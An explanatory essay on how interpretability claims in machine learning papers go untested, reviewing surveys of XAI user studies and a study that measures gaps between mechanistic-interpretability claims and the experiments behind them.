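# How untested interpretability claims spread through the machine learning literature

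## What does it mean to call a model interpretable, and what would count as testing it?

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it produces a given output. A model here is a function that a computer fits to examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Some fitted functions are short enough to print on a card, but a large neural network has billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can work out what it will do by reading them. Researchers call such a model a black box. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods meant to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people.

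People ask for interpretability when a model's accuracy score doesn't measure something they care about. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. Someone who understood the model might have caught this problem, which test accuracy could not expose.

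The usual definition of interpretability, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), is the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The words "to a human" make interpretability a relation between a model and a reader, so examining the model alone isn't enough to show that it is interpretable.

### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

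Researchers call a model interpretable in two main senses. In the first, the model is simple enough to read directly. The standard example is a decision list, a series of if-then-else rules in which the first rule from the top that fits the case determines the output. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) points out that any decision tree can be rewritten as a decision list. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a list of three rules that uses only age and number of past crimes and predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS is a proprietary score that takes more than 130 inputs, and US courts use it in bail and parole decisions.

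In the other use, the model stays opaque and a separate method explains it afterwards. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Another common method fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single input, and the linear model serves as the explanation.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how XAI papers evaluate their methods, uses $f$ for the model and $e$ for the explanation, which makes the difference exact. For a readable model, $e = f$, because the rules a person reads are the rules the computer runs. For an after-the-fact method, $e$ and $f$ are different objects, so someone has to check how well the explanation matches what the model computes. This match is called faithfulness.

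Rudin argues that an explanation can never match its model perfectly, since a perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation therefore has to leave something out. Rudin's better argument is that what remains may be inaccurate. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the recidivism data, so an explanation built on race could reproduce a model's predictions closely even if the model never received race as an input. The explanation would then be wrong about the reasons for those predictions. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

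Looking at a few explanations does not show whether they are correct. Nauta and colleagues distinguish how plausible an explanation seems from how correct it is. A saliency map that looks sensible may have little to do with the network's computation, and one that looks absurd may accurately reflect a network that learned something absurd. They use the term "anecdotal evidence" for a handful of reasonable-looking examples, which may have been picked for the purpose.

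### Lipton's argument that the word covers several properties

Lipton notes that papers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. He concludes that the term has no settled meaning, rather than one that everyone agrees on but nobody has written down. Even the reasons papers give for wanting interpretability differ: trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

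The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable differ too. After-the-fact explanation is one family. The other is transparency, which Lipton splits according to what a person understands:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
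- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Linear models have long been claimed to be more interpretable than deep networks. The claim holds for algorithmic transparency, because the mathematics of training a linear model is well understood. But nobody can simulate a linear model with several thousand inputs. Developers also often need elaborate hand-engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and the individual weights then lose their plain meaning. Even with plain inputs, the weights depend on what else the model includes. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can change sign when old age and immune deficiency are added. A deep network usually takes raw or lightly processed inputs, so at least its inputs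 mean something to a reader. Lipton also denies that rules are interpretable by nature, since an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The paper recommends that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should define the term. If they mean that the model is transparent, they can show this directly. If they mean that it can be explained after the fact, they should state an objective for the explanation and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

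*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is weak evidence about the literature. It is a critical essay that cites examples but does not sample or count papers, so its "many papers" is an informed impression. Its conceptual argument doesn't need a count, because one model that is transparent in one sense and opaque in another shows that "interpretable" is ambiguous without further explanation.

### Three levels of test

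Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by who takes part and what they do.

At the most demanding level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, the intended users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of a model's explanations, and the researchers record whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the improvement with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped, which is a hard baseline to match.

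Human-grounded tests use lay people and a simplified task. A researcher shows crowd workers an explanation and an input and asks them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Lay people are cheaper to recruit than experts, and the results apply more to explanations in general than to any one job.

Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. The researcher computes a proxy metric, a number that stands in for interpretability, such as how many non-zero weights a linear model has, and shows that the new method scores better than competing methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim say proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, though they also allow them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. A paper that reports only sparsity therefore relies on an earlier human study, and it matters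 whether that study exists. Their general rule is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation".

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that counting the lines in a rule set, the obvious proxy for interpretability, can miss the larger burden that newly defined concepts place on readers. In this human-grounded test, participants used handwritten rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. They predicted the system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact would alter the answer. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added roughly one second to response time, an effect that survived statistical correction in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined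 concept added about six seconds in both settings. Neither had a clear effect on accuracy.

Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first, so any difficulty probably showed up in response time rather than accuracy. Only 128 of the 300 people recruited for the two length experiments remained after the researchers excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, so the study describes people who could already read such rules.

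Testing whether an explanation is faithful to a model takes a different experiment from testing whether people understand the model. Someone given the race-based explanation from Rudin's example may predict the model's outputs very well but be mistaken about how the model reaches them. One way to check faithfulness is to alter the inputs that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes.

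### Looking inside a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, and much of the research involves reading or altering them. Three tools are used repeatedly, and the descriptions here follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

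A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a recoverable form, but the network may not use it.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations, usually with ones recorded on an altered version of that input, and measures how the output changes. A large change is evidence that the replaced activations help cause the original output, though others may contribute too.

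A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Researchers or language models then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it most, and the name is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

All this can be done without measuring whether a person understands the result. Barez and colleagues propose judging mechanistic work on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Their main measure of human interpretability is the rate at which people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation, minus the rate without it, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind.

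### Unmeasured claims and their neighbours

An interpretability claim is a statement that people can understand a model, or that a method reveals how the model works. The claim is *unmeasured* when neither the paper that makes it nor the source cited for it reports a test. An unmeasured claim may still be true.

Suppose a paper presents a list of ten rules for deciding loan applications and calls it interpretable without measuring whether it is. The first rule refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, the second approves anyone remaining whose income is above a certain level, and so on. Many readers would expect the list to be interpretable, and they may be right, but there are reasons to check. Rule eight applies only to applicants not covered by the first seven rules, so anyone who reads it alone will misread it. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports a comparison by Lakkaraju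 and colleagues in which people interpreted independent if-then rules more accurately and efficiently than if-then-else lists.

Whether a ten-rule list needs an experiment depends on the claim made about it. A reader can verify that every decision follows from the ten rules by reading them, and Lipton says authors can show this kind of transparency directly. The claim that loan officers can understand how the system decides is about people, so it needs to be tested with loan officers. Because "interpretable" can mean either, it is easy to move from the first claim to the second without noticing the change.

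A paper can also cite a test instead of running one. Lage and colleagues mention a 2011 credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, which found that users were more accurate with decision tables than with other kinds of model. If the loan paper cites that study, its claim no longer counts as unmeasured under the definition above, although the result favours tables over lists.

Now suppose the authors report that their list has ten rules and the best competing list has forty. They have tested the claim only by a proxy metric, the length of the list. A shorter list probably helps, but if the ten rules use terms like "stable earner" that the reader has to look up, the experiment with the aliens suggests that it could help less than the difference in length implies.

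The claim is *false* if it does not hold, whether or not anyone has checked. To test it, a researcher could give loan officers the list and twenty applications, ask them to predict the decisions, and compare their accuracy with that of officers who never saw the list. Equally poor predictions from both groups would be evidence against the claim for those officers and that task, though a small or badly designed study could miss real understanding.

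The claim is *exaggerated* if the evidence supports something narrower than the wording. Suppose the officers predict the decisions correctly, but the claim in the abstract is that the list allows regulators to detect discrimination. A rule about postcodes might discriminate, and nobody asked the officers to look for that. The claim-evidence gap is the difference between what is claimed and what the experiment can show.

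These labels can overlap, since an untested claim may also be false. In an audit of the literature, a missing user study shows only that a claim is unmeasured or supported by just a proxy, and a test is needed to show that the claim is false.

### Preprints, surveys and conference review

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. A few reviewers, usually researchers with submissions of their own, read each paper over some weeks and recommend acceptance or rejection. Many authors also post a preprint on a public server, before review or without it, and other researchers can cite it immediately. Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller and generally review papers more lightly. Lipton's essay appeared at one in 2016.

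Newcomers often read surveys instead of the earlier papers that the surveys gather and organise. Some surveys follow a fixed procedure. Nauta and colleagues, for example, collected papers from twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. Other surveys are overviews by specialists. The survey by Barez and colleagues is a preprint, and it uses colour to show which of its representative citations have been formally published and which have not passed peer review.

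Lage and colleagues describe an assumption behind much of this work, that a paper would not have passed peer review if people could not understand the form of explanation it proposed. This relies heavily on the judgment of reviewers, who are in a different position from a loan officer with an applicant across the desk. A reviewer is an expert in machine learning looking at a figure that the authors chose.

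## How many papers that claim explainability test it?

Published estimates of how often explainability papers test their methods on people range from under 1% to more than half. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures.

### Where 54% and 0.7% come from

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. They first looked for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" very close to "AI" or "machine learning". This search returned 18,254 papers, excluding review articles and papers not in English. They then kept only the 253 papers whose title or abstract also had a word for people followed closely by a word for testing, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people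 assessed each paper. They set 16 aside as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their methods on people.

This gives two percentages:

$$\frac{128}{237} \approx 54\% \qquad\qquad \frac{128}{18{,}254} \approx 0.7\%$$

The 54% is a share of only the on-topic papers that somebody read. The 0.7% is correct only if none of the 18,001 unread papers contains a human evaluation.

That assumption is almost certainly false, so 0.7% is a lower bound. Abstracts are short, and authors may leave a user study out of them. The search can also miss studies that abstracts do mention, because its words for testing are variants of experiment, test, trial, evaluate, validate, feedback and interview, but not "study". An abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants" doesn't match unless it also contains one of the other pairs. For example, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*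 (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 200 people, but its abstract would not have passed the filter.

Suh and colleagues point out that the rate would be only 7% even if their search were off by a factor of ten, but that factor is a guess. If 5% of the unread papers had run a human study, the overall rate would be about 5.6%, and if 15% had, it would be about 15.5%. Reading a random sample of a few hundred unread papers would show which is closer, but they did not draw one.

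The denominators are also imprecise. "Transparent AI" is a common phrase in writing on law and policy, which has no method to test. Suh and colleagues calculated that if off-topic papers were as common in the full set as among the 253, the result would still be about 0.7%. But off-topic papers could easily be more common among those that never mention testing people. Suh and colleagues describe the 237 as papers that claim human explainability, but they selected them by keyword, and one matching phrase, "human feedback", often refers to a way of training models.

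The paper's title is based on the 0.7% figure, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, repeated in a news article. The article reports 126 validated papers instead of 128. It also mentions "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all", of which fewer than a dozen offer any validation, but there was no such group. The claim seems to come from the paper's statement that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide validation. That ratio is also wrong, because all 128 validated papers came from the group that did mention human testing. Ashley Suh told the laboratory that the team had expected a rate of 40%, or perhaps 30%, but the rate among the papers they read was higher than that.

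### Searches aimed at user studies

Other researchers have searched for user studies directly. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counts 220 XAI papers with user studies from January 2012 to July 2022, including 84 from 2021. The total is well above 128, although the search ended almost three years before Suh and colleagues published theirs. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviews 97 such papers. Its search terms included "user study" and "participant", neither of which Suh and colleagues used.

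In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, a paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed the largest collection of XAI papers with user studies, 607 in total. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the rate would be 3.3%, nearly five times the published figure.

The two sets of papers may not be directly comparable. The ICML paper's abstract doesn't give the years covered or the search terms used to find the 607 papers. The inclusion rules could also differ. The 607 may include user studies of explanations that other researchers invented, whereas Suh and colleagues checked whether a paper tested the method it proposed. So the 607 papers are good evidence that human studies are more common than Suh's 128 would suggest, but they can't establish a rate.

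### Samples in which every paper was examined

A better way to get a rate is to choose a set of papers first and then read them all. Nauta and colleagues did this for the years 2014 to 2020. Of the 606 conference papers they collected, 312 introduced an XAI method. One in three of those relied on anecdotal evidence alone, and one in five included a user study. The user-study rate is almost thirty times the 0.7% figure, probably because they read every paper they counted and included only papers with a new method to evaluate. Their count is now mostly of historical interest because it ends before most of the current work on language models.

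Smaller reviews gave less encouraging results. Suh and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found no empirical testing in 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI, and another in which 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning had no user testing. Samples this small and specialised are weak evidence about the whole field.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) published the newest count in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers. The papers came from six meetings of the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. About 11% of the papers claimed to run a user study and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, so at least about a third claimed neither.

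Moshkovitz and colleagues say that they counted claims. The language model recorded whether a paper claims to have run a user study, without judging the study's quality. To check its answers, they answered 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question by hand, and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). With twenty questions, that's roughly one check per question, so nobody knows how accurate the model was on user studies. Because few papers claim to have run one, even a low error rate matters. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in twenty, that would account for almost half of the 11%. The rate barely changed from one conference to another, but this doesn't rule out an error that the model made equally often at all of them.

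The same method gave 19% for CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% for ACL, a language processing conference, both in 2025. Both samples are small. The CVPR percentages for this and most other questions are consistent with a sample of 26 papers, so 19% probably means five papers.

The difference between the 20% from 2014–2020 and the 11% from 2023–2025 doesn't show that user studies have become rarer. Nauta and colleagues covered twelve conferences and only papers with new methods, while Moshkovitz and colleagues covered three conference series and included papers that analyse existing methods. The higher rates at CVPR and ACL suggest that the choice of conference alone could explain a difference of this size. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

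### Papers that apply a method and call the model explainable

Most papers in these samples are by people who research explanations. Many other papers apply an existing explanation method to, say, a medical model and then call the model explainable. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, asked how often such papers evaluate the explanations at all, with or without human participants. They counted a case study or a computed measure of faithfulness as an evaluation.

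They searched Scopus for English-language application papers from 2016 to 2022 that referred to LIME or SHAP, the two most popular explanation tools. LIME fits a small linear model around a single input, and SHAP gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. The search returned 487 papers, of which 286 were open access and 281 could be downloaded. Mainali read these 281 in full and excluded 94, mostly surveys, tutorials and papers that used no explanation method. Of the remaining 187 papers, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations.

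About a third of the papers that proposed a new explanation method evaluated it (16 of 49), compared with only 14% of those that used existing methods (19 of 138). Authors who use an existing method seem to assume that its explanations have already been tested.

They may be right, because a claim does not count as unmeasured if the source cited for it reports a relevant test. Mainali and Weber reply that the quality of these explanations varies widely between applications, so a test in one doesn't carry over to another. That seems right for a claim like "doctors can rely on these explanations". Still, their 81% figure covers only open-access papers that mention two particular tools, judged mainly by one reader, so it can't be generalized to all of explainable AI.

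### How good are the human studies?

All the counts of user studies give weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part and 3 gave only an approximate number. Some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students to test systems meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

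Pičulin and colleagues found similar problems in their much larger set of 607 papers. Most lacked a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, and most were hard to reproduce and had little connection to real users or applications.

The missing comparisons matter because people can do well on a task for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Suppose loan officers see a model's explanations and then predict its decisions correctly 80% of the time. They might have managed 80% without the explanations, by knowing about loans. A baseline group that gets no explanation would show whether that is so. If officers also become more confident or satisfied when given a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, then the content of the real explanation was not responsible.

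Asking people whether they understand an explanation is not an adequate test of it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) criticises the reliance on satisfaction surveys and investigates whether they can distinguish useful explanations from placebos. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings tracked their ability to predict an AI's decisions only when the explanations were fully correct, so the ratings were uninformative for flawed explanations, which a test most needs to detect.

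Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and found that many neglect the explanation itself. For example, a participant who likes a diagnostic tool may like its interface or accuracy rather than its explanations. They also found a lack of validated questionnaires and proper documentation. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) adds that researchers tend to reuse questionable study designs and that the findings are hard to compare.

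More than 0.7% of papers run a human study, but the share that run a good one is probably lower than any of these rates.

### Does every claim need a human study?

Some papers without a user study make no claims about people. If a paper claims only that a saliency map matches what the network computes, a user study would be the wrong test. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on metrics that need no participants, explains why. If the map for a photo of a bird highlights the background, a person can't tell whether the network used the background or the map is wrong. People who approve only of maps that highlight the bird could therefore reward a method for hiding a flaw in the network.

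This objection is correct, so a paper with a good faithfulness test and no participants may have tested exactly what it claimed. But papers often also claim that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model, and Baer and colleagues tested that claim.

The researchers invented a task in which a simulated AI sorted time series, shown as line plots, into two classes. Participants could not rely on prior knowledge, as they might with photos of birds. A heatmap on each plot marked the part that the AI had supposedly used. Because the researchers had built the AI's rule, they knew which part it actually used and could make the heatmap overlap with that part by exactly 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at one of these levels. They made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without it to measure their understanding.

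People predicted less accurately when the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. Going from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

Correctness therefore matters, but a better faithfulness score does not guarantee better understanding. The study used one artificial task with about 50 people per group, and the inconclusive result at 85% doesn't show that small errors are harmless. It is still a more direct test than the six earlier studies that Baer and colleagues discuss. Three of them compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones, but measured how well people did a task with the AI's help, not whether they understood the AI.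 The other three compared explanation methods on images, but the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as correctness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reach a similar view by argument. They think faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. For example, a faithful explanation might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved them if they were younger, but the applicant can't act on that.

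#### Models that are simple by design

Suh and colleagues gave a 0 to papers that said their model was explainable by design and so needed no human experiment. As with the ten-rule loan list, whether that is fair depends on the claim: the 0 is fair if the paper claims that the intended users will understand its rules, but a mistake if it claims only that the rules determine every decision.

Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, which works only if someone receives and understands it. They also cite earlier work in which experts vastly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped design. This is a problem for the common practice of treating a few specialists' involvement in developing a model as evidence that the model is understandable.

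The exemption could cover many papers. The language model used in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues classed about half the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. Nobody has sorted those papers by whether they claim only that the model is transparent or also that people will understand it.

#### Research on how networks work

Another exception is research that uses explanations to discover something experts can check directly. Suh and colleagues accept this exception but suspect it applies to a small minority of papers. That may be true of Scopus as a whole, but it is less likely at machine learning conferences, where Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 19% of explainability papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. They say they are mainly criticizing methods claimed to be useful to particular people, not work on model internals that tries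 to advance the science.

Such work still needs evidence that its account of the network is right. It just doesn't need loan officers.

#### Cost and bias

Nauta and colleagues report criticisms that user studies are expensive, are rarely replicable, and often depend on poorly paid crowd workers. Suh and colleagues reply that standard machine learning datasets also took a long time to collect and contain human biases, but researchers use them anyway.

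The comparison is only partly convincing. Two research groups can run their models on the same dataset and compare the scores, but they can't easily test their explanations on the same people under the same conditions. A better answer to the cost problem builds on Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to validate proxy metrics on people first. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose doing this for each task, and later papers on that task could then use the metric without recruiting anyone. The results from Baer and colleagues suggest that researchers shouldn't skip this validation.

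### What the counts can support

None of these counts gives the exact number of untested claims, because none included a systematic check of each paper's citations for an earlier study that tested the claim. Suh and colleagues leave open whether a paper should get credit for citing such evidence. The counts of user studies also don't separate claims about people from claims about faithfulness.

| Source | Papers counted | Result | What it can support |
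|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 237 on-topic papers with human-testing terms in the title or abstract | 54% tested with people | Many papers that use such terms do not report a human study of their method |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers found by keyword, of which 253 were read | 0.7% tested with people | A floor for the rate of human studies |
| *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* | XAI user-study papers, January 2012 to July 2022 | 220 papers | The 128 found by Suh and colleagues is probably an undercount |
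| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 XAI papers with user studies | Most lack a baseline or placebo explanation | Weak design is common among existing studies; no rate for the field |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | 1 in 3 used anecdotes alone; 1 in 5 tested with users | A historical rate for major conferences |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2025 | 11% claimed a user study; 56% claimed a faithfulness test | A rough recent rate of what papers claim to have tested |
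| Mainali and Weber | 187 open-access application papers that refer to SHAP or LIME, 2016–2022 | 81% had no evaluation of the explanations | Evaluation is uncommon when authors apply these tools |

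## Do mechanistic papers claim more than their experiments show?

Mechanistic interpretability papers mostly make claims about networks, so they need experiments on those networks that support their wording. A typical paper trains a probe or patches some activations, then reports that the model "encodes" a concept or that certain components are "the circuit" for a behaviour. Whether that claims too much depends on what the experiment can establish and on what terms like "encodes" and "circuit" mean, and researchers agree less about the terms than about the experiments.

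In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare claims with experiments using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The ladder has three rungs. Questions on the lowest rung, association, are about whether A goes along with B. Questions on the second, intervention, are about whether changing A changes B. Questions on the highest, counterfactuals, are about whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung isn't enough to answer a question on the rung above.

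### Refusal on three rungs

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Let $h$ be the model's activations at some layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

A probe gives evidence on the first rung. If a researcher can train one to predict refusal from $h$, then

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y),$$

which means that knowing the activations improves the guess. The researcher can now say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents it there. Suppose an earlier layer detects that a prompt mentions explosives, and this affects both $h$ and the refusal by separate routes. The probe would still work, even if removing what it reads from $h$ made no difference to the model's behaviour.

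Patching gives evidence on the second rung. The researcher sets the activations to some other value $\tilde{h}$ and compares

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$$

with the ordinary refusal rate. The $do$ marks a value that the researcher imposed rather than observed. If patching raises refusals from 20% to 70% of the test prompts, then changing these activations changes refusal on prompts like those. It doesn't follow that they are *the* refusal mechanism, since other components might have the same effect. Nor does it follow that the same change would defeat a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

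The third rung concerns which change to the activations would have made the model refuse one prompt $x_0$ on which a jailbreak succeeded. The average from the patching experiment can't identify that change, because the patched model still complied with 30% of the prompts and $x_0$ could be one of them. The researcher needs to find a $\tilde{h}$ for which $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0) = 1$. Finding one supports a claim about that run of the model, but extending the claim to other prompts requires further assumptions.

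In medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, whereas a researcher can run the same prompt through a network twice and change one thing. But Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires specifying what stays fixed while $h$ changes. They list as an open question when patching and a true counterfactual coincide in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The distinction between the second and third rungs is therefore less settled than the one between the first and second, and most of the gaps they went on to count are between the second and third.

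### Counting the gaps

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how often papers claim more than their methods support. They looked at 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, including conference papers, workshop papers and preprints. They chose the papers to span the main methods, without formal sampling. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted 186 claims from the papers and gave each one two numbers.

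The method rung is the highest rung the experiment can reach. Probes and lists of active SAE features are on rung 1. Rung 2 includes patching, ablation (switching a component off) and steering (adding a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction). Rung 3 is for tests that a component is necessary or that a mechanism is unique.

The claim rung depends on the wording. "Correlates with" and "is decodable from" are on rung 1, "mediates" and "causally affects" are on rung 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are on rung 3. The gap score is then

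$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung}).$$

For example, the instructions to annotators include the sentence "The model encodes subject-verb agreement in this subspace". If the evidence is a probe, the method rung is 1, the claim rung is 3 and the gap is 2. If the researchers had patched the subspace and seen the model's grammar change, the gap would be 1. If they had used only a probe and written that agreement "is decodable from" the subspace, the gap would be 0. It would also be 0 if they had run a patching experiment and reported only a correlation, because the formula doesn't count understatement.

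Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 had a gap above zero (53.5%, 95% interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 of them and two rungs for 23. In 12 of the 99, the gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, and counting those as zero lowers the overall rate to 47%. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%, though there were only seven applied papers.

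Gaps were about as common in claims from abstracts (72 of 135, or 53.3%) as in claims from elsewhere in the papers (27 of 51, or 52.9%). This counts against the idea that inflation happens mainly in abstracts, where authors have little space and want attention. But only 51 claims came from outside abstracts, and the true rates could easily differ by 15 percentage points in either direction. The data on location were also the least reliable. When 43 claims were checked against the original papers, 16% needed correction, and most of those corrections concerned where the claim appeared.

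### How much depends on the annotator?

Joshi and colleagues had seven language models classify the same 186 claims with the same instructions. The share of claims classified as having a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large. One of the seven was Claude Opus 4.5, which had earlier classified claims in an interactive session with human oversight. Working from a fixed prompt, it classified 41.9% of the claims as having a gap, which is below the published interval. That interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of annotator, so it overstates the precision of the result. The seven rates average about 51%, so "roughly half" is a reasonable summary of the models' classifications.

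The models' ratings agreed less on the papers' language than on their experiments. All seven models gave the same method rung to 70% of the claims, but the same claim rung to only 34%. The agreement score was 0.66 for the method rung and 0.56 for the claim rung, and Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance to count a score above 0.6 as substantial. Even high agreement would not have shown that the ratings were correct, because all the models learned from text that includes this literature and may reproduce its habits.

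People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples given to the models and set up the check of 43 claims, but no group of human experts independently scored the whole set. Joshi and colleagues also kept the list of papers private so that authors could first examine how their own work had been annotated. Without the list, it is hard for outsiders to compare the scores with the full papers.

### What does "encodes" mean?

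The result depends most on how a few common words are defined. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers say a model "encodes" a concept when they mean only that a probe can read it. Their own appendix uses the word both ways, putting "encodes" on rung 3 in the instructions to annotators but "X encodes Y" on rung 1 in the checklist for authors. An author who followed the checklist after a probing experiment could write "encodes" and then receive the largest possible gap score.

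The phrase "the circuit" raises a similar problem. The annotators counted it as a rung-3 claim because "the" implies there is only one. But elsewhere in the appendix, Joshi and colleagues explain that moving from "a circuit exists" to "this is the only circuit" is not a mismatch between rungs. The experiment may be on the right rung and still leave other circuits possible. "The circuit" may also just mean "the circuit we found".

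Researchers don't agree about "necessary" either. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary if removing it makes the behaviour worse, which an ablation can show directly. But in the pilot study, using the word "necessary" on the basis of an ablation counts as a one-rung gap.

Readers who take "the circuit" to mean the only one will often be misled, whatever the authors intended. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran circuit discovery for one task on one small model under thousands of defensible combinations of settings, and 73% of pairs of combinations led to different descriptions of the mechanism. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed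 papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found both partly correct.

### Hedges and readers

The annotators also scored "may encode" as though it said "encodes". Joshi and colleagues chose this rule to measure what someone skimming an abstract, or a policymaker citing it, might take away. It probably didn't change the total much, since the annotator noted an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. But a paper that refers to "the circuit" in its abstract gets the same score whether or not its discussion section says that other circuits may exist. Comparing abstracts with the rest of the paper therefore can't show whether authors are more careful after the abstract.

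The gap score is only a proxy for misunderstanding, because nobody asked readers what they took away. A direct test would show researchers and policymakers a sentence such as "the model encodes deception in layer 20" and ask what they expect to happen if someone edits that layer. If specialists expect nothing in particular but policymakers expect the model to stop deceiving people, the word "encodes" is risky only outside the field.

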